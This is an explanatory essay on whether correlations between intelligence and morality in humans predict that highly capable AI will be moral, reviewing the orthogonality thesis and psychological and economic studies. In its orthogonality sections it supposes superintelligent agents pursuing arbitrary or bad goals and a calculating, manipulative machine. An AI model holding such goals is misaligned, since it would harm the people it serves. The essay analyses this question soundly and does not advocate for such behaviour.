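# What correlations between intelligence and morality in humans can and cannot imply for artificial minds

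## The inference from people to machines, and the terms it needs

Psychologists and criminologists have long measured how intelligence correlates with moral judgement and conduct in people. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people use these findings to predict how very capable machines will behave. The simplest version of the argument is that smarter people are on average more moral, so a machine far smarter than any person will be more moral too. Advances in AI would then make it safer by themselves, but if the argument is wrong, a developer could build a system that outperforms people at every task and has no regard for them.

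Older philosophical arguments support a similar conclusion. Socrates held that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant based moral agency on reason. Those arguments apply to any rational being and don't rely on data. The inference from human studies is empirical, so it depends on what researchers have measured and how far their results generalize.

Researchers usually express a tendency that holds only on average as a correlation, *r*, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two measures rise and fall together in a group. At 1, a person's place on one measure fixes their place on the other. At 0, there is no straight-line relationship that helps predict one measure from the other, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. A person's place is usually given in standard deviations (SDs), a unit based on how far scores typically lie from the average. Test makers scale IQ so that the average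 is 100 and one SD is 15 points, which puts about two thirds of people between 85 and 115.

Suppose the correlation between IQ and some measure of honesty were 0.2. People 15 IQ points above average would then score, on average, 0.2 standard deviations above average for honesty. If both measures follow the bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence would have a 56 percent chance of above-average honesty, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation. A tendency of that size can matter across a population of millions and still leave many intelligent people dishonest.

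### The five steps

To get from a correlation among people to a forecast about a machine, one has to assume five things.

1. **The measures capture values and the relevant kind of intelligence.** Criminal convictions are a proxy for moral values, a stand-in that researchers can count, and some offenders never get caught. IQ tests, for their part, would have to track the ability that a more advanced machine has more of.
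2. **Intelligence causes the moral difference.** Children from secure homes might both do better on tests and get into less trouble. A third factor like this, a confounder, could produce the correlation even if intelligence did nothing.
3. **The effect holds when one mind becomes smarter.** A comparison between two people of different intelligence is a comparison between two upbringings and two characters as well. A developer who improves a system changes that system, and nobody has swapped it for a different person.
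4. **The effect continues past the human range.** All the human data come from people, and the machine in the conclusion is far more able than any of them.
5. **The effect holds for minds that are not human.** Nearly all people have some capacity for attachment and guilt, and some concern for their reputation. Intelligence may improve conduct by helping people to act on those motives, in which case it would have nothing to work with in a machine that lacked them.

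A person can accept some of these assumptions and doubt others, but the inference needs all five. Someone who gave each a 70 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a 17 percent chance. That figure is only the chance that the human evidence applies to machines. Machines might turn out well for other reasons, such as developers training them to, and the failure of an assumption is not evidence that they will turn out badly.

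### How people judge an intelligent machine

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested whether ordinary people expect morality to come with intelligence. It reports nine studies with 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for the result it gives. Participants read a short description of an AI or, in some studies, a man called Tom, and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the AI or Tom to be, mostly on scales from 1 to 7.

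The researchers varied how intelligent the AI was described as being. In Pilot Study A, some participants read that experts expect AI to surpass the most intelligent humans, perhaps soon, and others read that experts think this is not close to happening. In Study 1a, participants read that experts had tested a system called OmegaAI and found its intelligence either extremely high or very low, and that they should take this assessment as correct. In other studies, each participant rated OmegaAI twice, the second time after reading that a breakthrough in machine learning had sharply raised its intelligence. The description of the breakthrough mentioned learning and problem solving but not ethics.

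The table gives the effects on ratings of the AI in seven of the studies. The unit is Cohen's *d*, a difference in averages divided by an SD. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | What changed in the description | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Optimistic forecast for AI instead of a pessimistic one | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B | Success at vaccine design instead of failure | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
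| Pilot C | An AI like current chatbots becomes superintelligent | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | A basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
| 1a | Very high intelligence instead of very low | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
| 2b | An AI becomes far better at achieving its goals | +1.07 (motivation) | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| 3 | As in 2b, but participants rate the expected change directly | +0.92 (motivation) | +0.78 | +0.46 |

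The rows are only loosely comparable, because the SD is of individual changes in Pilots C and D and in Studies 2b and 3, but of ratings across people in the others. Myers and Everett themselves point out that Pilot B is flawed, because an AI that helps to find a vaccine has done something good as well as clever.

Perceived morality rose with the AI's intelligence every time, though sometimes not by much. In Pilot C it rose from 3.22 to 3.46 on the 7-point scale, and in Study 1a it was 2.55 for the unintelligent AI and 3.49 for the intelligent one. But Myers and Everett report in their supplementary materials that participants in Study 1a rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than the average person. So these participants thought that intelligence makes a machine more moral, but not that it makes the machine more moral than us. The simple inference needs the second claim if it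 is to reassure anyone.

Participants who rate a more intelligent machine as "more moral" might mean only that it knows the moral rules better. Studies 2a, 2b and 3 therefore measured moral competence (understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, explaining a judgement) separately from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). Participants also read that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is working towards, which gives a more intelligent agent no obvious reason to care more about anyone. Ratings of competence rose the most, but ratings of motivation also rose. In Study 2b, ratings of motivation rose more for the AI (*d* = 1.07) than for Tom (*d* = 0.56).

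Expected danger rose in four of the seven studies, stayed flat in one, and fell slightly in two. Myers and Everett suggest that a description of high intelligence makes people expect both more power to do harm and more goodwill, and that these two expectations have opposite effects on how much danger they expect. That fits Study 3, where participants who expected a larger gain in moral motivation also expected a smaller increase in danger.

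In the before-and-after studies, a second round of questions could lead people to raise every rating. Pilot C counts against this, since a breakthrough in OmegaAI's *morality* barely changed its rated intelligence (4.90 before, 5.02 after). The studies are still limited because they used British samples and fictional scenarios, and measured opinions instead of behaviour. It is also unclear whether participants were reasoning from people to machines. If they had simply applied a belief about humans to the AI, the effect should have been no larger for OmegaAI than for Tom, yet in Study 1b the boost in intelligence raised the AI's perceived morality by 0.89 points more than it raised Tom's. Myers and Everett speculate that people see human morality as intuitive and not dependent on great intellect, but suppose that a machine would have to work it out.

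### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known objection to the inference is the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, illustrates the difference between final goals and means with a person who has a gun to their head. The person will open doors or fill in papers with great care, but only as a means to their final goal of staying alive. The threat changes what they work at without changing how intelligent they are.

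Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, so he pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. For example, a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

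Armstrong defends a narrower version, the possibility claim, which says that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies this for some goal must hold that a human society desperate to build an efficient system with that goal would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. He also asks the reader to imagine an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Anyone could connect it to an AI of ordinary ability with any goal they chose. That AI would ask the oracle which action best serves its goal and then take it, so the pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. Someone who rejects the possibility claim therefore has to explain why nobody could ever build the oracle.

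The practical claim is that the AI systems people are likely to build will not acquire good goals merely by becoming more intelligent. Armstrong presents this as a warning to AI designers that they must work to instil the goals they value. According to a note above an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, his target was the instinctive belief that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". The possibility claim does not establish the practical one. Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a small part of the space of goals, and an argument about what can exist does not show which goals their systems are likely to end up with. The same gap appears in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, which states that at least one suitable agent exists among all possible designs, whatever researchers may want to build.

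Neither claim is that intelligence and morality are uncorrelated. The confusion comes partly from the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) includes two small informal polls of people in the effective altruism community. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The polls are too small and too sensitive to wording to show much more than that people use both readings.

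Intelligence and benevolence can be correlated even if both claims are true. In an invented example, 990 of a thousand highly intelligent machines are benevolent, compared with 500 of a thousand less intelligent ones. The correlation is strong, but the possibility claim is still true because ten highly intelligent machines have bad goals. The practical claim may also be true, if the 990 are benevolent only because their developers took more care with the goals of their most capable systems.

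The example also helps in assessing some human evidence that Armstrong uses on the other side. He opens with a list of scientists whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton) to evil (Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners). A few names are enough to prove that a person can have both great intelligence and bad character, but estimating a correlation requires a sample that wasn't picked by hand.

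People disagree about whether the thesis is true of humans. Some say it plainly is not, because in their experience bright people are kinder. They argue that much nastiness comes from bad reasoning or weak self-control, and that intelligent people are less prone to both. They add that if intelligence and decency go together in the one highly intelligent species we know, anyone who expects machines to be different should explain why. Sceptics reply that clever people may just be better at not getting caught, or may have easier ways than crime to solve their problems.

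Other sceptics do not dispute the correlation, but argue that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so a pattern among humans may not hold for other minds. Bostrom compares Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, with Benny Hill, the television comedian. Their personalities seem very different to us, but their brains had the same layers and types of neuron, and their minds were close together in the space of all possible minds. Arbital adds that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible minds, and the claim "some mind has this property" has that many chances to be true.

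This argument works as a defence of the possibility claim, because a survey of one corner of the space of possible minds cannot rule out what lies elsewhere. It does less to support the practical claim, because developers do not draw minds at random from the whole space. They choose designs, train many of them on text that people wrote, and discard the ones that behave badly. Counting possible minds cannot settle how closely the resulting systems resemble humans in the respects that make intelligent people behave better.

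## What studies of people find

The inference starts from the premise that more intelligent people are on average more moral. Researchers have tested versions of this premise since at least 1930, and the results depend on which part of morality they measure. More intelligent people are more likely to vote and to give to charity. But they seem no more or less willing to sacrifice one person to save several in a thought experiment. In two recent British studies, they supported every moral value on the questionnaire less strongly.

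### Moral reasoning

*Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a critical review in the *Journal of Intelligence*, describes a 1941 paper in which Wiggam wrote that science had established that moral character rises with intelligence. Part of his evidence came from Hartshorne and May, who had tested over 10,000 pupils aged 8 to 16 for lying, cheating and stealing. Wiggam reported that the brighter pupils were more honest, but he gave no data on whether the tests of morals were reliable.

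Many later studies compared gifted pupils with others on the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and asks people to rate and rank the considerations that bear on them. Gifted pupils usually scored higher. The review objects that researchers treated giftedness as equivalent to intelligence, often without saying how anyone had assessed it. A 2022 Spanish study of 44 children relied on an unspecified professional's judgement instead of an intelligence test. Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, add that teachers often choose the pupils for gifted programmes and are influenced by pupils' family background and conscientiousness. They also cite critics who think that the Defining Issues Test is largely a test of verbal ability. If so, its correlation with intelligence shows little more than that scores on two tests of mental ability are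 correlated.

Beißert and Hasselhorn tried to avoid these problems in a study of 129 German children aged six to eight. They recruited about half from gifted programmes but gave every child the same non-verbal reasoning test, and IQs ranged from 82 to 145. Each child heard four stories, in which a child steals sweets, hides someone's property, picks on someone or refuses to share with a needy child. Every child said all four acts were wrong, so the children did not differ in their knowledge of these rules. The interviewers also asked the children how they would feel if they had done each act themselves, and why. Children who said they would feel bad because the victim was hurt scored higher for moral motivation than those who said they would feel bad because a teacher might find out. Children who said they would feel good for selfish reasons scored lowest.

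Intelligence had a correlation of 0.04 with moral motivation and −0.03 with a similar measure of guilt. The researchers had expected both to be positive. Only 125 children had complete scores, so the margin of error around 0.04 runs from about −0.14 to 0.21. That makes a strong correlation unlikely but doesn't rule out a weak one. The children were also bright, with an average IQ of 118, and Beißert and Hasselhorn say intelligence might matter only up to a threshold that most of these children had passed.

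Studies of adults have more often used sacrificial dilemmas, in which people can save several others by killing or harming one. Accepting the sacrifice because of its outcome is a *consequentialist* answer, and refusing it because of rights or duties is a *deontological* one. According to an influential theory, refusing is a quick emotional response and accepting takes deliberation, so one might expect more intelligent people to accept more often. Earlier studies used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of riddles that each have a tempting wrong answer. One study of 41 people found a correlation of 0.39 between test scores and consequentialist judgement, but three larger studies, of 246 to 316 people, found correlations of 0.15, 0.08 and 0.00.

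Those riddles measure willingness to think hard as well as ability. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies, with 675 people in total, that tested ability by itself. Two groups of Belgian undergraduates worked through as many of 45 logic problems as they could in 12 minutes, and North American adults took a ten-word vocabulary test. In two of the studies, participants rated how appropriate each option was in ten dilemmas. The other study also included cases where the harm would achieve little, such as torturing someone to stop them vandalizing a bus stop, to separate concern for outcomes from a general tolerance of harm.

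Across the three studies, intelligence correlated at −0.02 with consequentialist judgement and 0.04 with deontological judgement. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that their data favoured no correlation over the expected positive one by a factor of 7.2, though the factor ranged from about 3 to 200 under other starting assumptions. Each study was designed to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, so these results are better evidence that a correlation is absent than the study of children is. They cover only a narrow matter, however, and philosophers disagree about which answer to these dilemmas is right, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that intelligent people are morally better or worse.

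### Moral values

*Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults* (Zakharin and Bates, 2025) reports the largest negative correlations. The study used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, which measures how strongly a person endorses six kinds of moral concern. Care and equality are called the *individualizing* foundations because they protect individuals. The four *binding* foundations, which hold groups together, are proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity.

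Earlier findings conflicted, so Zakharin and Bates tested four competing hypotheses about how intelligence relates to the six moral foundations. Intelligence might have no relationship with the foundations, strengthen all of them, or strengthen the individualizing ones while weakening the binding ones. The fourth hypothesis, the Morality Suppression Model, predicts that more intelligent people will endorse all six less.

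Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes two studies. In Study 1, 802 people in the United Kingdom filled in the questionnaire, and about two weeks later 463 of them took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. In Study 2, which the researchers registered in advance, another 857 people did both in one session. Across the two studies, 1,320 people had both sets of scores.

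The results matched the Morality Suppression Model in both studies. In Study 1, general intelligence (*g*, the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others) had a coefficient of −0.24 for the binding foundations and −0.19 for the individualizing foundations. In Study 2, the coefficients were −0.25 and −0.18. A coefficient of −0.24 means that people one standard deviation higher in general intelligence scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the binding foundations. These coefficients come from structural models, which are designed to remove measurement error, so they are usually somewhat stronger than plain correlations between test scores would be. The pattern was the same for men and women. Verbal ability had an additional negative link with purity.

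The close replication makes a fluke unlikely, but the result has more than one possible explanation. People who reason more may be less ready to accept a moral intuition at face value. Another possibility is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, and so score high on all six foundations. If that tendency is more common among people with lower test scores, it would produce part of the same pattern. The data are also self-reports from one country, and someone who reports less concern for care may be just as kind.

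Whether the result counts against intelligent people depends partly on the reader's own morality. Someone who thinks that purity and deference to authority have justified a good deal of cruelty might welcome lower scores on both. Lower scores on care are harder to welcome, but the evidence on care conflicts. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) reports on a study of over 15,000 Australians in which more intelligent people valued benevolence more, but tradition and conformity less.

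### Dark personality traits

Other studies look at callous and exploitative people. Psychologists call three such traits the dark triad: Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation), narcissism (a sense of superiority and a need to dominate) and psychopathy (lack of remorse and empathy, often with impulsive or criminal behaviour). Two opposing hypotheses about how these traits relate to intelligence both sound plausible. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people can get away with exploiting others because they are good at managing the consequences. The "compensatory" hypothesis is that less intelligent people turn to manipulation because they have little success by socially accepted means.

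*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples with 10,313 people and found no support for either a positive or a negative link between intelligence and the Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The average correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, and none was statistically significant. There were some signs that these averages hid differences between groups. More intelligent people were slightly more Machiavellian among students (0.08) and slightly less among other adults (−0.04), but O'Boyle and colleagues had few studies for such comparisons and asked for replication. They also excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, so their result is weak evidence about the most antisocial people.

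*General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) drew on 143 studies, including many studies of offenders. Machiavellianism and narcissism again had almost no correlation with intelligence (both about 0.02). Psychopathy had a correlation of −0.075 across 34,253 people, a sample large enough to leave little doubt that the correlation is negative. The negative link was with the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy. The interpersonal side, which covers superficial charm and manipulation, had no relationship with intelligence in Michels's analysis and a small positive one in another meta-analysis, *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (2019). People worried about a calculating machine have more reason to care about manipulation than impulsiveness, and in these data more intelligent people were no less manipulative.

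The 2019 meta-analysis found larger correlations for diagnoses based on persistent antisocial behaviour. The correlation was −0.13 for both antisocial personality disorder and conduct disorder, which is diagnosed mainly in children and teenagers. But for oppositional defiant disorder, which describes angry and defiant children, the correlation was positive, at 0.06.

Some results suggest that these averages are too close to zero. When Michels pooled the original scores from seven studies (966 people), the correlation between psychopathy and IQ was −0.32, although it was around −0.1 in most of the individual studies. Each study may have covered too narrow a range of people to show the full correlation (range restriction). But pooling can also exaggerate a correlation, if the samples with the most psychopathic people happened to have low IQs for some other reason. Michels gives more weight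 to the full meta-analysis. In a sample of 701 people, Clearer Thinking, an organization that makes online tools for reasoning, found correlations of −0.20 for narcissism and −0.24 for sadism, but again almost none for Machiavellianism (−0.02).

### Giving, voting and the overall pattern

The best evidence for the optimistic premise comes from people's behavior. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) describes a study by the economists Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson. People one standard deviation higher in intelligence were 40 percent more likely to donate to charity, 31 percent more likely to vote and 14 percent more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. According to Stewart-Williams's *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*, the data covered 1.2 million Swedes. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable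 giving* gives these percentages as the results for men and reports much the same pattern for women, except for cars.

The percentages are relative, so they look larger than correlations of similar strength. If 10 in 100 people of average intelligence gave to charity, a 40 percent increase would mean that 14 in 100 people one standard deviation above average did. More intelligent people also tend to commit less violent crime, trust others more and, in some experiments, cooperate more in repeated games.

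The table summarizes the main results. Negative figures reflect well on intelligent people when they are for dark traits or disorders, but usually not when they are for moral values.

| Outcome | Sample | *r* or nearest figure | Direction at higher intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality (Zakharin and Bates) | 1,320 UK adults in two studies | −0.24 and −0.25 (model coefficients) | Weaker endorsement |
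| Care and equality (Zakharin and Bates) | The same 1,320 adults | −0.19 and −0.18 (model coefficients) | Weaker endorsement |
| Accepting a sacrifice to save more people (Bostyn and colleagues) | 675 students and adults | −0.02 | No clear difference |
| Moral motivation (Beißert and Hasselhorn) | 125 German children | 0.04 | No clear difference |
| Dark triad (O'Boyle and colleagues) | 10,313 people, mostly North American | −0.05 to 0.03 | No clear difference |
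| Psychopathy (Michels) | 34,253 people, including offenders | −0.075 | Slightly less |
| Donating to charity (Uppsala University) | Swedes in a study of 1.2 million | 40 percent more likely per SD | More |
| Voting (Uppsala University) | Swedes in the same study | 31 percent more likely per SD | More |

Averaging these rows into one correlation between intelligence and morality would be a mistake. A person can agree less strongly with statements about kindness and still give more money away, so the British and Swedish results may both be right. Citing only the Swedish study will make the premise look solid, while citing only the British ones can make it look backwards. The tests of moral reasoning and personality give little support to either conclusion.

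### What a correlation of 0.2 means

Suppose, as in the earlier example about honesty, that intelligence and moral conduct both follow the bell curve and have a correlation of 0.2, which is larger in size than most of the correlations above. Squaring 0.2 gives 0.04, so intelligence accounts for 4 percent of the variance in moral conduct, the usual measure of how much people differ. The other 96 percent goes with everything else about them. In SD units,

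moral conduct = 0.2 × intelligence + 0.98 × everything else

where "everything else" is unrelated to intelligence, and 0.98 is the square root of 0.96.

Now pick two people at random and ask how often the more intelligent one is also the more moral. Plot the difference between them in intelligence along one axis and the difference in everything else along the other. Under the bell-curve assumption, the resulting point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. If the correlation were zero, the pairs in which the smarter person is also the more moral would fill two opposite quarters of the plot, or half of it. A correlation of *r* widens each quarter by an angle of arcsin(*r*), which for 0.2 is about 11.5 degrees. The chance is therefore

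1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

which comes to 56 percent for *r* = 0.2, the same chance as in the earlier example. For *r* = −0.25 it is 42 percent, and for *r* = 0.04 it is 51 percent. The smarter person would be the more moral three times out of four only if the correlation were about 0.71, and nothing in the table comes close to that.

Even at an IQ of 130, expected moral conduct is only 0.4 standard deviations above average, and about a third of people with that IQ would behave worse than the average person.

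The same correlation matters more when comparing large groups, because individual differences tend to cancel out. If everyone in one group of 100 people had an IQ of 115 and everyone in another group of 100 had an IQ of 100, the first group would have the better average conduct about 93 percent of the time. If only one person from each group were compared, the person with the higher IQ would have the better conduct 56 percent of the time.

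## What measures of moral behaviour record

Giving to charity, staying out of prison and agreeing with kind statements on a questionnaire can all come from caring about other people, but also from prudence, which means looking after one's own interests over the long run. Prudence takes foresight, such as seeing that a lie today may lose you a friend next year. More intelligent people could therefore behave better on average without caring more about anyone.

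A useful check on any proxy for morality is to ask how a completely selfish person with good foresight would score on it. If that person would score as well as a kind person, the proxy can't be used to distinguish values from prudence.

### How a selfish planner would score

The planner would probably have no criminal convictions. Suppose a theft would bring in £1,000, with a 5 percent chance of conviction. If a conviction would cost the planner £50,000 in lost earnings, the expected cost is £2,500, which is more than the theft would bring in. For someone with poor job prospects, who would lose only £5,000, the expected cost is £250, so the theft is profitable. Neither needs to care about the victim to make this calculation. The planner might still commit crimes that the police rarely detect, and a count of convictions would miss those.

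A clean record can also come from following whatever rules are in force. In the United States before the Civil War, for example, federal law prohibited people from hiding escaped slaves but not from handing them over.

The planner would donate when this earns a good reputation and keep the money when nobody would find out. Economists study such choices with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger, who has no say. According to *Willingness to be the recipient during the dictator game*, most people share something even when the game is anonymous and played once, and both a preference for fairness and concern for reputation affect how much they give. The planner would give nothing in the anonymous version, so that version is a better test of values than a public donation.

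Voting is harder to explain as prudence. One vote almost never decides a national election, so a purely prudent person would often stay at home unless someone was likely to notice. The Swedish finding that more intelligent people vote more is therefore some evidence that they are more public-spirited, although they may simply follow politics more closely.

The planner could score well on a questionnaire about helping others without lying. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, gave 759 Chinese students a reasoning test and a 21-item altruism scale, and found a correlation of 0.29 between the two scores. One item was "I have supported family members when they are feeling down", and a planner who wanted loyal relatives would have done that. Guo and colleagues suggest that intelligent people may be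 more aware of the long-term benefits of a good reputation, and that helping may be less of a burden to them because they have more resources.

They also found that scores on an empathy questionnaire accounted for a little over a quarter of the link between intelligence and altruism. If the students answered accurately, prudence does not fully explain the link. But claiming empathy on a form requires no sacrifice, and students who exaggerated their helpfulness may have exaggerated their empathy too.

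### When cooperation pays a selfish player

Researchers can calculate what the planner would do more exactly for cooperation than for any other proxy. They usually study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from an experiment in Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos's *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019.

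| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 48 for you, 48 for your partner | 12 for you, 50 for your partner |
| **You defect** | 50 for you, 12 for your partner | 25 each |

If the game is played once, a selfish player should defect. Defecting earns 2 points more if the partner cooperates (50 instead of 48) and 13 more if the partner defects (25 instead of 12). Two selfish players will therefore get 25 each, when they could have had 48 each by cooperating.

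When the game is repeated with the same partner, the partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Experimenters usually end such games at random. If the players knew which round was the last, a selfish player would defect in it, which would remove the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or four if δ is 0.75.

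Now suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every remaining round, a strategy called *grim trigger*. A player who always cooperates with this partner can expect a total of

48/(1 − δ)

A player who defects from the start gets 50 once and 25 in each later round, for an expected total of

50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating yields at least as many points as defecting when 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, which means δ must be at least 2/25, or 0.08. Delaying the defection doesn't help, because the comparison is the same in every round. With δ at 0.75, cooperating is worth 192 points and defecting 125. So even an entirely selfish player will cooperate if they expect to meet this partner again.

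Players don't know what strategy their partner is using. Opening with cooperation loses 13 points in the first round against someone who always defects, but gains 67 points (192 − 125) against a grim-trigger partner. A selfish player who thinks the partner must be one or the other should therefore cooperate if the chance of grim trigger is above 13/80, or about 16 percent. With δ at 0.5, relationships are shorter and the gain is only 21 points (96 − 75), so the chance has to be above 13/34, or about 38 percent.

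### Intelligence in repeated games

The economist Garett Jones collected results from repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) reports that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, a college admissions test. The result held up in several robustness checks, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of intelligence because universities with different SAT averages also differ in other ways, such as how wealthy their students are.

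Jones explains it by patience and perceptiveness, and argues in a later piece for a general audience that people with higher IQs understand more quickly what game they are playing and give more weight to the rewards of long-term cooperation. The selfish planner would have both advantages.

Proto and colleagues compared students at one English university, Warwick. Participants took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play repeated games for money, in separate groups of higher and lower scorers. They played for about 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each repeated game. The researchers did not say how they had formed the groups, and of the roughly 100 participants they asked afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence.

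In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75, the two groups began by cooperating at similar rates. The higher-scoring group's rate then rose to between 80 and 90 percent, while the lower-scoring group's stayed at about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues also tried a shorter prisoner's dilemma and three other games to find out what caused the gap.

In the *Stag Hunt*, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but either can settle for hunting a hare alone. In the *Battle of the Sexes*, they earn points only if they make different choices, and one choice earns more than the other, so the fair solution is to take turns. The *Battle of the Sexes with Compromise* adds an option that gives both players a good payoff, but either player can exploit it to get a little more.

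| Game | δ | Best fair arrangement | Effect of breaking it in that round | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | Both cooperate, 48 each | Gain of 2 | Large |
| Battle of the Sexes with Compromise | 0.75 | Both compromise, 48 each | Gain of 4 | Higher scorers compromised more |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.5 | Both cooperate, 48 each | Gain of 2 | None, except in one session |
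| Stag Hunt | 0.75 | Both hunt the stag, 48 each | Loss of 23 | None |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.75 | Take turns at 48 and 25 | Loss of 25 or 48 | None in payoffs, though higher scorers took turns more often |

With δ at 0.75, the gap appeared only in games where a player could gain now by breaking an arrangement and lose more later. Lower scorers were more likely to defect right after a round in which both players cooperated. Proto and colleagues treat this as an error, because it earns less over the whole game, and compare it with "goal neglect", in which a person knows a rule but fails to apply it. Higher scorers were no more forgiving, and met defection with defection at least as often as lower scorers did.

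The results of the shorter prisoner's dilemma count against the idea that intelligent people are simply keener to cooperate. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose. Selfish players could have kept cooperation going in the shorter game too, but they had less to gain from it. Among higher scorers in the longer game, conditional cooperation earned 43 percent more than constant defection by the end, while in the shorter game the two earned about the same. An earlier version of the study, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2018), describes the cooperation of more intelligent participants as "payoff sensitive and not automatic".

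When Proto and colleagues asked some participants about their motives, higher and lower scorers did not differ significantly in how strongly they agreed that they had cooperated because it was right, or because it made them feel nice. In other sessions, the researchers grouped people by Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable group cooperated about 10 percent more from the first round, but the difference shrank with experience. Intelligence showed the opposite pattern, with no difference at first and a large one later, as one would expect if intelligence helped people learn which choices earned more.

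None of this shows that the higher scorers were selfish. Kind people also stop cooperating with partners who keep defecting, and two questions about motives are weak evidence that two groups have the same values. When higher and lower scorers played together, everyone cooperated more and their earnings converged, so there was no sign that the higher scorers exploited the others. But exploitation would have been a poor strategy because partners could retaliate, so the planner would have avoided it too.

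### Games played once

If intelligence mainly improves prudence, its link with cooperation should weaken or reverse when the game is anonymous and played once. Some evidence fits this prediction. *In Search of Homo economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes how 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs played several economic games, including the dictator game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Thirty-one, about 7 percent, behaved like *Homo economicus*, the rational and self-interested person of economic theory, and never left anything for their partners. They had high IQs and tended to deliberate before deciding. According to PsyPost, they were less impulsive than even the people who always cooperated.

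Discover reports that the selfish group had an average IQ of 107, roughly 10 points above that of the other participants. If IQ had its usual spread in this sample, that gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17 between intelligence and belonging to the group. Discover also notes that the group's scores overlapped a good deal with everyone else's. Another 39 participants were nearly as selfish but acted on impulse. A study that put all 70 together would have mixed calculated selfishness with impulsive selfishness.

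A small experiment in London also found less cooperation among more intelligent people. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Kanazawa and Fontaine had 68 people, mostly students, play a single anonymous round. Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. With these payoffs, a selfish player could benefit from cooperating in a repeated game if there was at least a 50 percent chance of another round, but this game had only one. Of those with above-median scores, 37 percent cooperated, compared with 53 percent of the rest. The link between IQ and defection was only just statistically significant, and with so few participants the result is weak evidence.

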